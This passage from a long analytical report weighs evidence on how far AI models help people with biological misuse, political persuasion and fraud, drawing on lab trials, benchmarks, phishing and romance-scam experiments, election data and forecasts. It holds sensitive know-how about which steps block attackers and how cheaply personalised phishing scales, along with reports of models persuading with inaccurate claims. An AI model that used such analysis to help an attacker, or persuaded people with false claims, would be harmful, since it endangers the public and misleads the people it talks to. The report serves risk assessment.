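The same explanation may not apply to virus production. Participants could attempt that task only after succeeding at cell culture. The published percentages imply that about 53 people with models qualified and 14 succeeded, while 42 people without models qualified and 9 succeeded. So roughly half of the model group's advantage in virus production came from getting more people through cell culture, and nearly three-quarters of the model users who qualified still failed. Some of them may have run out of time or never tried. It is unknown how many of the other failures were due to bad advice and how many to bad technique.

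### Would newer models do better?

Rodriguez and colleagues compared the mid-2025 models with models from 2026. They report that the newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better. For novices, the second change may matter more. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone usually beat novices who could consult them, and a model that needs less skilful prompting should narrow that gap.

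The comparison supports the view that models will help people more at the bench, but it covers only the quality of advice. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such a trial as yet to be done, and Active Site says it is committed to repeating its own trial.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of how well models plan molecular cloning, gives reason to expect a smaller improvement. The leading models can do many of the separate operations but do not yet reliably combine them into a complete, working plan. They seldom fail for lack of basic knowledge. A failed plan typically reads as complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knows what the experiment requires can spot the mistake.

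Torres described much the same problem in the models of 2025. Newer models may now choose the right materials but make errors in details that a novice is even less able to check. However, an experienced biologist would catch most of these errors in a routine check, and *BenchBench-Cloning* suggests that a system could check its own plan in the same way before presenting it. If developers manage that, the remaining gap could close fairly quickly.

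Repeating the trial with current models should raise the success rate in cloning well above 16%, perhaps towards 30%, if bad advice was the main obstacle, but should change it little if the main obstacle was a lack of manual skill. The results would need to be compared with the control group's, because an improvement in both groups could just mean that the new participants were more able.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

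The argument about one trial reflects an older disagreement about how much laboratory skill depends on knowledge that nobody can write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, made the best-known case for a lasting barrier in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She examined past programmes, including those of the Soviet Union, Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo, and argued that money, materials and documents were not enough. Much of the skill belonged to particular people and to teams who had worked together, and it spread poorly where secrecy or bad management kept specialists apart. On this view, a model that supplies written procedures gives an attacker something that failed programmes often already had.

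Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. When an experiment fails, someone has to work out why and change the next attempt, a skill that is hard to learn from a textbook.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They write for SecureBio, and Mak also worked on the reanalysis of the Active Site trial, so the two articles are not independent of each other. Their estimates of how long a beginner needs are:

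| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are a real barrier for novices, but they claim that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, that 7,500 students a year take part in the iGEM engineering biology competition, and that amateurs have altered the genes of bacteria at home.

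These examples show that many people can learn basic laboratory work, but students usually learn it from teachers and each other, and a lone attacker would have neither. The Active Site trial is a better guide to what people learn without a teacher, and its results partly fit the table. Most participants mastered the warm-up, and more than half kept cells alive, but only about 6% completed all three core tasks, which Active Site regards as foundational skills. This suggests that learning several basic skills and succeeding with all of them is much harder than learning any one. It does not refute the estimates, because eight weeks of half-days amount to only about four weeks of full-time work.

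Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. They use this case and past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses to list what makes such projects succeed, and argue that language models can put those elements into words. They also discussed recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA with three models from 2024, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon.

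The evidence is not strong enough to support that conclusion. The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes master difficult practical chemistry, but one success gives no indication of how many others tried and failed, and growing a virus presents different problems from making an explosive. The conversations tested what the models could do, not how much they would help a novice. In the Active Site trial, novices used newer models on tasks meant as safe stand-ins for this kind of work, and most of the novices failed. However, they were students paid by the hour, and Brent and McKelvey are concerned with far more motivated people.

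The two sides are partly discussing different projects. Many state programmes tried to produce agents in large quantities and turn them into reliable weapons, which takes a large organisation. Jia and colleagues, like Brent and McKelvey, are considering a small effort to make a pathogen that someone has already described. The problems of managing a secret programme matter less to one person in a small laboratory. But Aum Shinrikyo was much closer to that case than the state programmes were, and it failed despite having a trained virologist and written procedures.

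Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history also predates chatbots, which can do more than a document. Whether that matters depends on the kind of tacit knowledge, which Jia and colleagues classify using a scheme from earlier research. Some of it is expert judgment that people could put into words but seldom do. A text model can supply this judgment if it has learned it, and better models should supply more of it. People have to acquire muscle memory through practice. Other knowledge belongs to a group whose members coordinate their work, and written advice is a poor substitute for such a group.

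Advice can help even with skills that depend on muscle memory, because someone who quickly learns what went wrong wastes fewer attempts and gets more useful practice. That would explain why people with models succeeded at cell culture sooner and after fewer tries. If so, better models might increase uplift even where manual skill is the obstacle, although more slowly than where the obstacle is a bad plan.

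Current models still seem weak at the most difficult expert judgments. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real drug discovery and genomics projects, up to a point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. The best two agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a correct decision. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. The test is small, it comes from a company with an interest in the problem, and it treats the laboratory's actual decision as the right answer, although another choice might have worked as well.

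Reilly and colleagues also found that a one-sentence hint could show that a model had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. A trained biologist can often supply a hint that a novice usually cannot, which is another reason to expect people with some training to gain more from current models at the bench. The Los Alamos and Active Site trials included only novices, so they cannot show how large that gain is.

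## What can text do on its own in persuasion and fraud?

In persuasion and fraud, the text itself is often the attack. A scammer can send a model's email as written, and a model that argues with a voter is already doing the persuading, whereas someone still has to carry out a laboratory procedure that a model provides. Mistakes also matter less than in laboratory work, where one critical error can ruin a protocol. A fraudulent email can make money even if it fails with nine in ten recipients.

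In the biology trials, a model helped a person do a task, but in persuasion and fraud it can replace the person. Measuring uplift therefore often means comparing the model with a human persuader. An attacker may gain because each message works better, or because the same money buys far more messages.

### Contests against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of persuasion. The team, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether the persuader was human or a model. A control group chatted with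 a model about a non-political topic.

The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to argue with facts and evidence. They raised agreement by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. Every group of humans did worse:

| Human persuaders | Gain in agreement over control (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
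| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

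The models' advantage seems to come from writing more text in less time. A typical model reply was 294 words long and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). An attacker has no reason to limit a model this way, but readers might force messages to be shorter by ignoring long ones from strangers.

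The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. The model's effect was about three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p difference is better established. However, the sums were very small, and participants had only just received the bonus they were giving from.

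Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, the models' effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

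### What makes a model more persuasive

An earlier study by an overlapping team looked for the source of this ability. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, and measured how much each change added to the shift in opinion:

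| Change | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.6 |
| Further training aimed at persuasion (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

The further training in the second row used about 56,000 past conversations to teach a separate scoring model to predict which reply would change a listener's mind. The scoring model then picked the best of at least 12 drafts at every turn. This raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that wants a persuasive model therefore does not need access to the largest ones.

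The study found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among the big companies' finished products. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. On the study's overall trend, gaining that much from size alone would take about 160 times as much computation (10^(3.5/1.59) ≈ 160). Models could therefore become more persuasive without any jump in scale.

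The successful changes all led the models to make more factual claims. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. The effect of the speed limit in the 2026 study is consistent with this explanation, since the limit cut the models' output from about 37 claims per conversation to 12. But it also made their messages shorter and slower, so it can't show that the claims themselves caused the persuasion.

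A model's claims do not have to be true to persuade people. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive. Listeners did not notice the errors. In the 2026 study, whether people felt their partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

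### Phishing and romance scams

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving away a password. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent harmless imitations to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Some employees got the same generic email as everyone else in their group, and others got a personalised one.

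| Type of email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by humans | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 3.7% |
| Personalised by models | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher (100 emails) | 24.2% |

The first two rows are the closest to a test of text-only use, and they show no uplift. A model that wrote one email for everybody did no better than an old template. For the personalised emails, software searched the web for each address, and small open-weight models turned the results into a profile and then a message. The gain from personalising therefore came from a system that could look things up. A person could paste the same details into a chatbot, but that would be much slower.

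The researchers say personalisation almost tripled clicks. That is probably too high, because everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while most people who got a generic one had none. Among the 600 or so recipients of generic emails who did have a public profile, click rates averaged about 6%, which would make the ratio about 1.7. On the other hand, the university had warned everyone that a phishing exercise was coming, and better models would probably have written better emails.

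The larger change is in cost. The researcher spent seven minutes on each personalised email, or about half an hour of skilled work per click. The models' emails cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. Each was less than half as likely to get a click, but at that price it becomes affordable to write to thousands of people individually.

Other experiments suggest that better models can match human experts on quality too. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports click rates of 54% for fully automated personalised emails, 54% for emails by human experts and 12% for a control group. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* describes an earlier experiment with click rates of 37% for emails by GPT-4 and 74% for emails that followed an expert method. Together, the results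 suggest rapid progress from half the experts' click rate to parity, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because each study divided only about 100 people among several groups, and the recipients and emails differed between studies.

Romance scams depend on text for much longer, because scammers build a relationship over weeks of messages before steering the victim into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied one such operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff and found that 87% worked on making contact and building trust, almost entirely by scripted chat. Senior staff took over to extract the money, which also required fraudulent websites and a way to launder the proceeds. A model could therefore do most of the work even if it could not run the whole scam.

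To test the trust-building stage, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers text with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was a model with added software for memory and realistic timing. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded about ten volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded about four (18%).

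This is good evidence that a model can pass as a friend for a week, but weak evidence that it is better at fraud than a criminal, because the human partners were university employees with six hours of training. The human partners also recommended a puzzle app while the model recommended a productivity app, so some volunteers may just have preferred one of the apps.

### From the experiment to the election

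Participants in persuasion experiments have already agreed to a conversation, usually for pay, whereas a campaign first has to get people's attention. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a Democratic firm that used AI to text American voters before the 2026 midterm elections. By the firm's count, it sent over 3 million messages and had over 35,000 conversations, so only about 1 message in 86 led to a conversation.

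In an experiment before the 2024 presidential election, about 1 in 25 American participants switched to the candidate the chatbot favoured, according to *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025). At that rate, those 35,000 conversations might change roughly 1,400 voting intentions. In the United States, only a third of the effect remained after a month (*Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025), which would leave fewer than 500. That could still decide a very close local race, but it is a small effect for 3 million messages. These estimates may also be too high, because some of the firm's conversations only asked voters what they cared about, and people don't always vote as they intend.

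Firm opinions also limit persuasion, though less than people often assume. In the candidate experiments, chatbots moved opposing voters by almost 4 points out of 100 in the United States and by up to 10 in Canada and Poland. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because most people had already made up their minds about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Opponents were easier to persuade on specific policies, which many people know less about. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

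Evidence from elections is less direct. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that the 2026 vote passed without major disruption and that the Democrats won by a wide margin, as many polls had predicted. Groups spent more than $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, mostly for Republicans. Three networks of accounts linked to China drew most of their attention from within their own circles. However, the advertisements were largely video, and many candidates who used them lost but might have lost by more without them.

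*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) used detection software on nearly 30,000 samples of campaign text and identified 7.6% as AI-generated. Candidates rarely disclosed their use of AI. The true share could be higher because the software may miss text that a model only edited. A count of messages also doesn't show how many votes they changed.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) challenges the reassuring view of the 2024 elections. It accepts that AI fakes of events that never happened were less common than researchers had expected, but argues that looking mainly for deception misses other uses. In Taiwan and India, it found people openly using AI to promote candidates, and adversaries using it to dominate public discussion. Ordinary promotional text is harder to notice than a fake video and could matter more in total. These findings show that AI was used more widely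 than a search for fakes suggests, but they don't show that it changed a result. Overall, the evidence counts against a large, visible effect on recent elections, though it can't rule out a shift of a percentage point or less in a close race.

### A growing number of small harms

Text-only models already help people who misuse them for persuasion, and that help has probably grown. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which AI was no more persuasive than people on average, whereas models now beat champion debaters. The evidence of growth is weaker for fraud because the comparison over time rests on small studies, but automation already gives criminals personalisation they could not previously afford.

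Of the factors in the formula for risk, models have so far most increased the number of attempts. The 43 online-safety specialists convened for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) also emphasised the scale and speed of attacks. The harm from each success is usually limited to one victim's savings or one voter's opinion, so the total builds up gradually. Banks, police and email providers can see losses rising and respond, whereas a single successful release of a contagious pathogen might cause a catastrophe before anyone could react.

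Gradual harm can still be very large. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts over four years in which romance scams still depended on human labour. A single success can also do disproportionate damage if a phishing email gives attackers access to a hospital or a power company, or if a few hundred votes decide a national election.

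Chatbots could also come to have a large influence on people without any campaign having to win their attention. Hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and whoever controls a chatbot can decide which positions it argues for. The persuasion experiments mostly measured the effect of one conversation, and that effect largely faded within a year. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen it.

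## Do more capable models mean more risk?

In fraud and persuasion, better text can do more harm directly. In biology, a better text model makes a successful attack more likely only if three premises hold: models keep improving at dangerous subjects, their users benefit from the improvement, and the improvement helps them with the steps where attackers now fail. The evidence is strong for the first premise and, for written work, fairly good for the second. The third is much less certain, and any forecast of the risk depends heavily on it.

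### Scores on virology questions

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Zhang and colleagues gave to novices, also shows how models have improved. SecureBio's original version has 322 questions about practical virology, many with images. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of AI reasoning models in the sciences, reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

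Later scores come from SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks results on the test.

| Who or what took the test | Released or tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialities | – | 22.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
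| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |

So o3 had already doubled the experts' score, and model scores rose by about 10 points over the next 14 months. GPT-5.5 scored higher than every expert who had taken the test.

These scores are hard to interpret because the marking gives no credit for a partly right answer. If a question has six statements and someone judges each correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, the expected score is *q*⁶. The experts' score of 22.1% then corresponds roughly to misjudging 22 statements in 100, o3's 43.8% to misjudging 13, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 54% to misjudging 10. The models are clearly ahead, but their lead on individual statements is smaller than their lead in scores, and one error in ten is still a lot for someone who has to make many decisions in a row.

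Models have recently progressed faster on another of SecureBio's tests, World-Class Biology, which requires free-form answers that only a handful of specialists would know. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5, while biologists with doctorates average less than 14%.

Models that anyone can download also score much higher than the experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models on the 107 virology questions that need no images. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and experts scored 21.1%. These results come from a 279-question version of the test released in July 2026, so they are not directly comparable with the scores in the table.

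One of the 13 models, Reflection AI's Beam, scored 52%. The company rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning in part that it does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Because that baseline moves as other models improve, a model can more than double the experts' score and still count as adding almost no risk if several others do the same.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that a better model could not score much higher. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research institute Epoch AI, found that most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biological knowledge had quickly become saturated, although models had mostly scored below experts on them in early 2023. The Virology Capabilities Test was an exception. A saturated test cannot show whether progress has continued,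 sped up or stopped, or which of two new models knows more, so its flat scores could easily be mistaken for a plateau in ability.

Models can still score higher on the Virology Capabilities Test, but comparing them with experts no longer helps track their progress, because a model has already beaten every expert tested. SecureBio now publishes a "Bio Capabilities Index" that combines results from many tests, which should make it easier to follow progress after any single test stops being useful.

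### From better answers to better results

A model's higher score does not guarantee that the person using it will score higher. Reflection AI likewise cautions that the virology questions do not measure whether a model improves anyone's experimental work.

Much of the improvement in models has carried over to users' written work, as the difference between trials of 2023 models and trials of 2025 models showed. But not every new release helps users more. In Anthropic's protocol trial, people who used Claude Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people who used the older Opus 4.5.

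One reason is that users have to catch the mistakes that more capable models still make. Three biologists at SecureBio spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5. In one exchange, the model misread a paper, drew a conclusion the paper did not support, and repeated it under further questioning until the biologist pointed out the error. A novice would probably have accepted the conclusion.

This obstacle should shrink as models become more accurate, because someone who cannot check an answer does best with a model that is rarely wrong. It may shrink slowly if the errors that remain are the hardest to notice, as *BenchBench-Cloning* found for experimental plans. Users can also learn to get more from the same model. The second premise seems likely to hold over several years of progress, even if it fails between one model and the next.

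### The steps that stop attackers

Suppose that a project has five steps and that failure at any one of them stops it. The first two are written work, such as planning and finding a procedure, and a novice completes each with probability 0.5. The other three are physical, with success rates of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. These numbers are invented. The chance of completing the whole project is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0045, or 0.45%

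Now suppose that a model raises the first two rates to 0.9 and leaves the rest alone:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0146, or 1.46%

That is a 3.2-fold rise. Even a perfect model that raised both rates to 1 would bring the total to only 1.8%, four times the original chance. Better planning could not raise it further, so any more growth would have to come from the physical steps.

The calculation assumes, unrealistically, that the steps are independent and that nobody gets a second try. People who are good at one step tend to be good at others. In the internet-only group of the Active Site trial, 18% completed the cloning task and 12% completed virus production. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, about 2% would have completed both. In fact 6.6% did, though that is only five people, so the comparison is rough. In the extreme case, where everyone who can do the hardest step can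 also do all the others, the overall chance in the example is 20% and better planning does not raise it.

Retries also raise the overall chance of success. With up to three attempts at every step, a novice would complete the project 16% of the time without the model and 21% of the time with it. The risk ratio falls from 3.2 to 1.3, but the absolute gain grows from 1 percentage point to 5. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that people can tell when a step has failed, which they often can't if the fault lies in the plan.

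With either change, help with the first two steps could still raise the overall chance of success at most fourfold. Help with the physical steps has a higher limit, and its effects multiply across steps. Hong and colleagues' best estimate was that models multiplied a novice's chance of completing a typical laboratory task by 1.42. If that applied to each of the three physical steps, the overall chance would rise by a further factor of 2.9 (1.42³), from 1.46% to about 4.2%, which is more than nine times the original chance. Modest help at several steps can therefore matter more than a perfect plan. But the credible interval for that estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which over three steps would multiply the overall chance by anything from 0.4 to 18, so the best laboratory trial so far is compatible with almost any answer to the third premise.

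Other evidence on the physical steps is thin. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) calls the gap between what AI can do on a computer and work in a physical laboratory "a significant constraint". But *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a SecureBio researcher, reports that the team tested AI-written protocols in real laboratories and found that they worked. This is good evidence that the written advice can be sound, but it doesn't show how well a novice would carry out the same protocol.

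The division into written steps first and physical steps later is also too simple, because some of the late steps are problems of organisation. David Manheim, who runs a non-profit research group, told Transformer that Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack killed far fewer people than it might have because the cult had not worked out how to release the gas. In the same article, Jasper Götting of SecureBio says that researchers understand this operational side less well than the laboratory work, which most evaluations concentrate on. If the fifth step in the example were organisational, text could help with that too, and the ceiling would rise from fourfold to twentyfold.

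### The sceptical case of 2024

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known case against the argument. It reviewed the published studies and concluded that language models of the time posed no immediate biological risk.

Part of their criticism concerned the quality of the evidence. In one alarming exercise from 2023, students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, but the exercise did not compare this with using the internet alone. The RAND and OpenAI trials made that comparison and found no significant uplift. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from an earlier model without publishing enough detail for anyone to check it. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had taken part in the RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic studies, so they were less independent of one another than they looked.

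Peppin and colleagues argued that information is usually needed only early on, and that an attacker must still make and release the biological agent. They cited an estimate that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They knew of no experiment that connected better access to information with success at any later step, and they urged researchers to study the whole process.

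The first part is out of date. It is no longer true that every study with a proper comparison finds nothing, because Zhang and colleagues and the AI Security Institute have since found large gains over the internet in written work. The sceptics were right that models mostly repeat what is already online, but they underestimated how much it helps to have that information put together. Götting told Transformer that typing a question and getting a synthesised answer is very different from "trying and probably failing" to find the pieces.

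The argument about later steps has held up better. The Active Site trial was roughly the kind of experiment that Peppin and colleagues had asked for, and its result supports their argument for now, although a later reanalysis suggests that better advice might have prevented many of the cloning failures. Peppin and colleagues limited their conclusion to the models of 2024 and called for better ways to study future ones. Their reasoning now supports a weaker claim than "no significant uplift", namely that text helps a good deal with the early steps and has not been shown to help much with the later ones. Newer models could overturn that claim.

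### Would experts gain dangerous help first?

Most of the trials test whether a model can turn a novice into a threat. There is a good case that trained people will get dangerous help earlier, and will already have had it for some time when novices start to succeed in trials.

If someone attempting the same five-step project has a success rate of 0.8 at each physical step, raising their success rate at each of the first two steps from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts their overall chance of success from 13% to 41%. The risk ratio is 3.2, the same as for the novice, but the gain is 29 percentage points instead of 1.

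Experts can also use a less reliable model than novices can. Suppose that a project depends on 20 pieces of advice, each of which is right 90% of the time, and that a single uncorrected error ruins it. A novice who catches no errors succeeds 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), while an expert who catches four in five errors succeeds 67% of the time. If the model is right 99% of the time, the novice succeeds 82% of the time and the expert 96%. Under these assumptions, experts benefit well before novices do, and novices catch up only when the model makes almost no errors.

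Evaluators' findings fit this pattern. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 tended to give general direction on risky questions but withhold practical detail. It concluded that such answers are probably of limited help to novices but could still assist experienced people, for example by pointing them to the obstacles in a line of research. GPT-5.5 also proposed a series of experiments that closely matched a study one of the scientists had not yet published. SecureBio reports that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained not to refuse gave "meaningful expert uplift" on work with both peaceful and harmful uses, although a human still had to make up for the model's poor judgement.

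These are a few scientists' impressions, with no control group, so they do not measure uplift in the strict sense. GPT-5.5's refusals also caused part of the gap between novices and experts, so removing them might narrow it. The most capable specialists have the least to learn about their own subject, so the largest gains may go to people with some training.

Whether earlier help for experts increases the danger depends on how many of them would misuse it. If one person in a million wanted to commit mass murder with a pathogen, a group of 30,000 fully capable people would contain 0.03 of them on average, while 30 million people with some relevant education would contain 30. On those numbers, the serious increase in risk comes when help spreads beyond the specialists. The rate probably isn't the same in both groups, though, since American investigators concluded that a government biodefence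 scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Trials with novices are therefore a reasonable guide to the larger danger, but they give poor early warning because experts get useful help sooner.

### What forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Before the Active Site results were known, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of novices would complete the three core laboratory tasks.

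| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical respondent expected models to roughly double the success rate. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they greatly overestimated how well novices would do with only the internet. People who learned their skills long ago may often make this mistake, but with only 17 virologists, the difference between the groups could also be chance.

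Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

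The respondents then imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk in that case was 0.7%, up from 0.3%. So they treated uplift in the laboratory as a real sign of danger, but expected the risk to grow much less than fivefold. That is reasonable, because the total risk includes laboratory accidents and attacks by people who need no help. If a third of the original risk grew fivefold and the rest stayed the same, the total would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

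They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the group with models was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the internet-only group stayed at 6.6%, the risk ratio in 2030 would be about 1.7.

The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. Chance alone would produce far more variation, since a true success rate of 7% could easily lead to anything from two to nine successes in a group that size. Such close agreement suggests that the forecasters moved towards the one result they had just seen. They also made these forecasts before the reanalysis of the cloning failures, which is a reason to expect more from newer models.

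Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations, while the laboratory result fell well short of them. The same kinds of forecaster have therefore underestimated what models can do and been too confident that novices would benefit. Whether their low forecasts for 2026 and 2030 prove right depends largely on whether bad advice or a lack of manual skill was the bigger obstacle in the trial.

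## What changes when a model can use tools?

Most trials so far have tested models that advise a person, who has to ask good questions, judge the answers and do the work. People failed to use much of the models' ability, which is why novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues usually scored lower than the best model did alone. An agent carries out many of the steps itself, so less depends on the user's skill.

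### How a text model becomes an agent

An agent can contain exactly the same model as a chatbot. The difference lies in the software around the model, called a scaffold, which runs a loop:

1. A person states a goal. The scaffold passes it to the model with a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line (a way of controlling a computer through typed instructions).
2. The model writes a command as text.
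3. The scaffold recognises the command, runs it and adds the result to the text so far. The result might be a web page, a number or an error message.
4. The model reads the longer text and writes its next command. The loop repeats until the model declares the task finished or the budget runs out.

A model that uses tools still only reads and writes text. A person could do the scaffold's job by typing each command into a computer and pasting the result back into the chat, but long tasks take far too many rounds for that.

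An agent can improve even when its model does not, because the scaffold is separate from the model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared scaffolds on a set of real programming problems. The best scaffolds of late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a very simple one. The gap has since narrowed, perhaps because the problems became too easy to show a difference. The report compared agents with other agents, so the result does not measure the step from chatbot to agent.

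Few studies isolate the effect of giving a model tools. In Anthropic's virology trial, the highest average score came from an agentic version of Mythos Preview, but comparing that score with the internet-only group's combines the effects of the tools and the model. To separate them, a trial would have to give people the same model with and without tools.

### What the loop fixes, and what it leaves

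A model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, but an agent, a model that can use tools, can look things up. In a test by AISI, agents had to find the DNA sequences needed to build a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The best agents could retrieve the sequences from online databases even when the instructions did not say which ones to get or where to find them.

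Language models also make mistakes when they count, calculate or copy long strings of letters. An agent can write a short program to do this instead, and the program copies 5,000 letters as reliably as five. This is directly relevant to the Active Site trial, where models often gave people wrong sequences for the cloning task.

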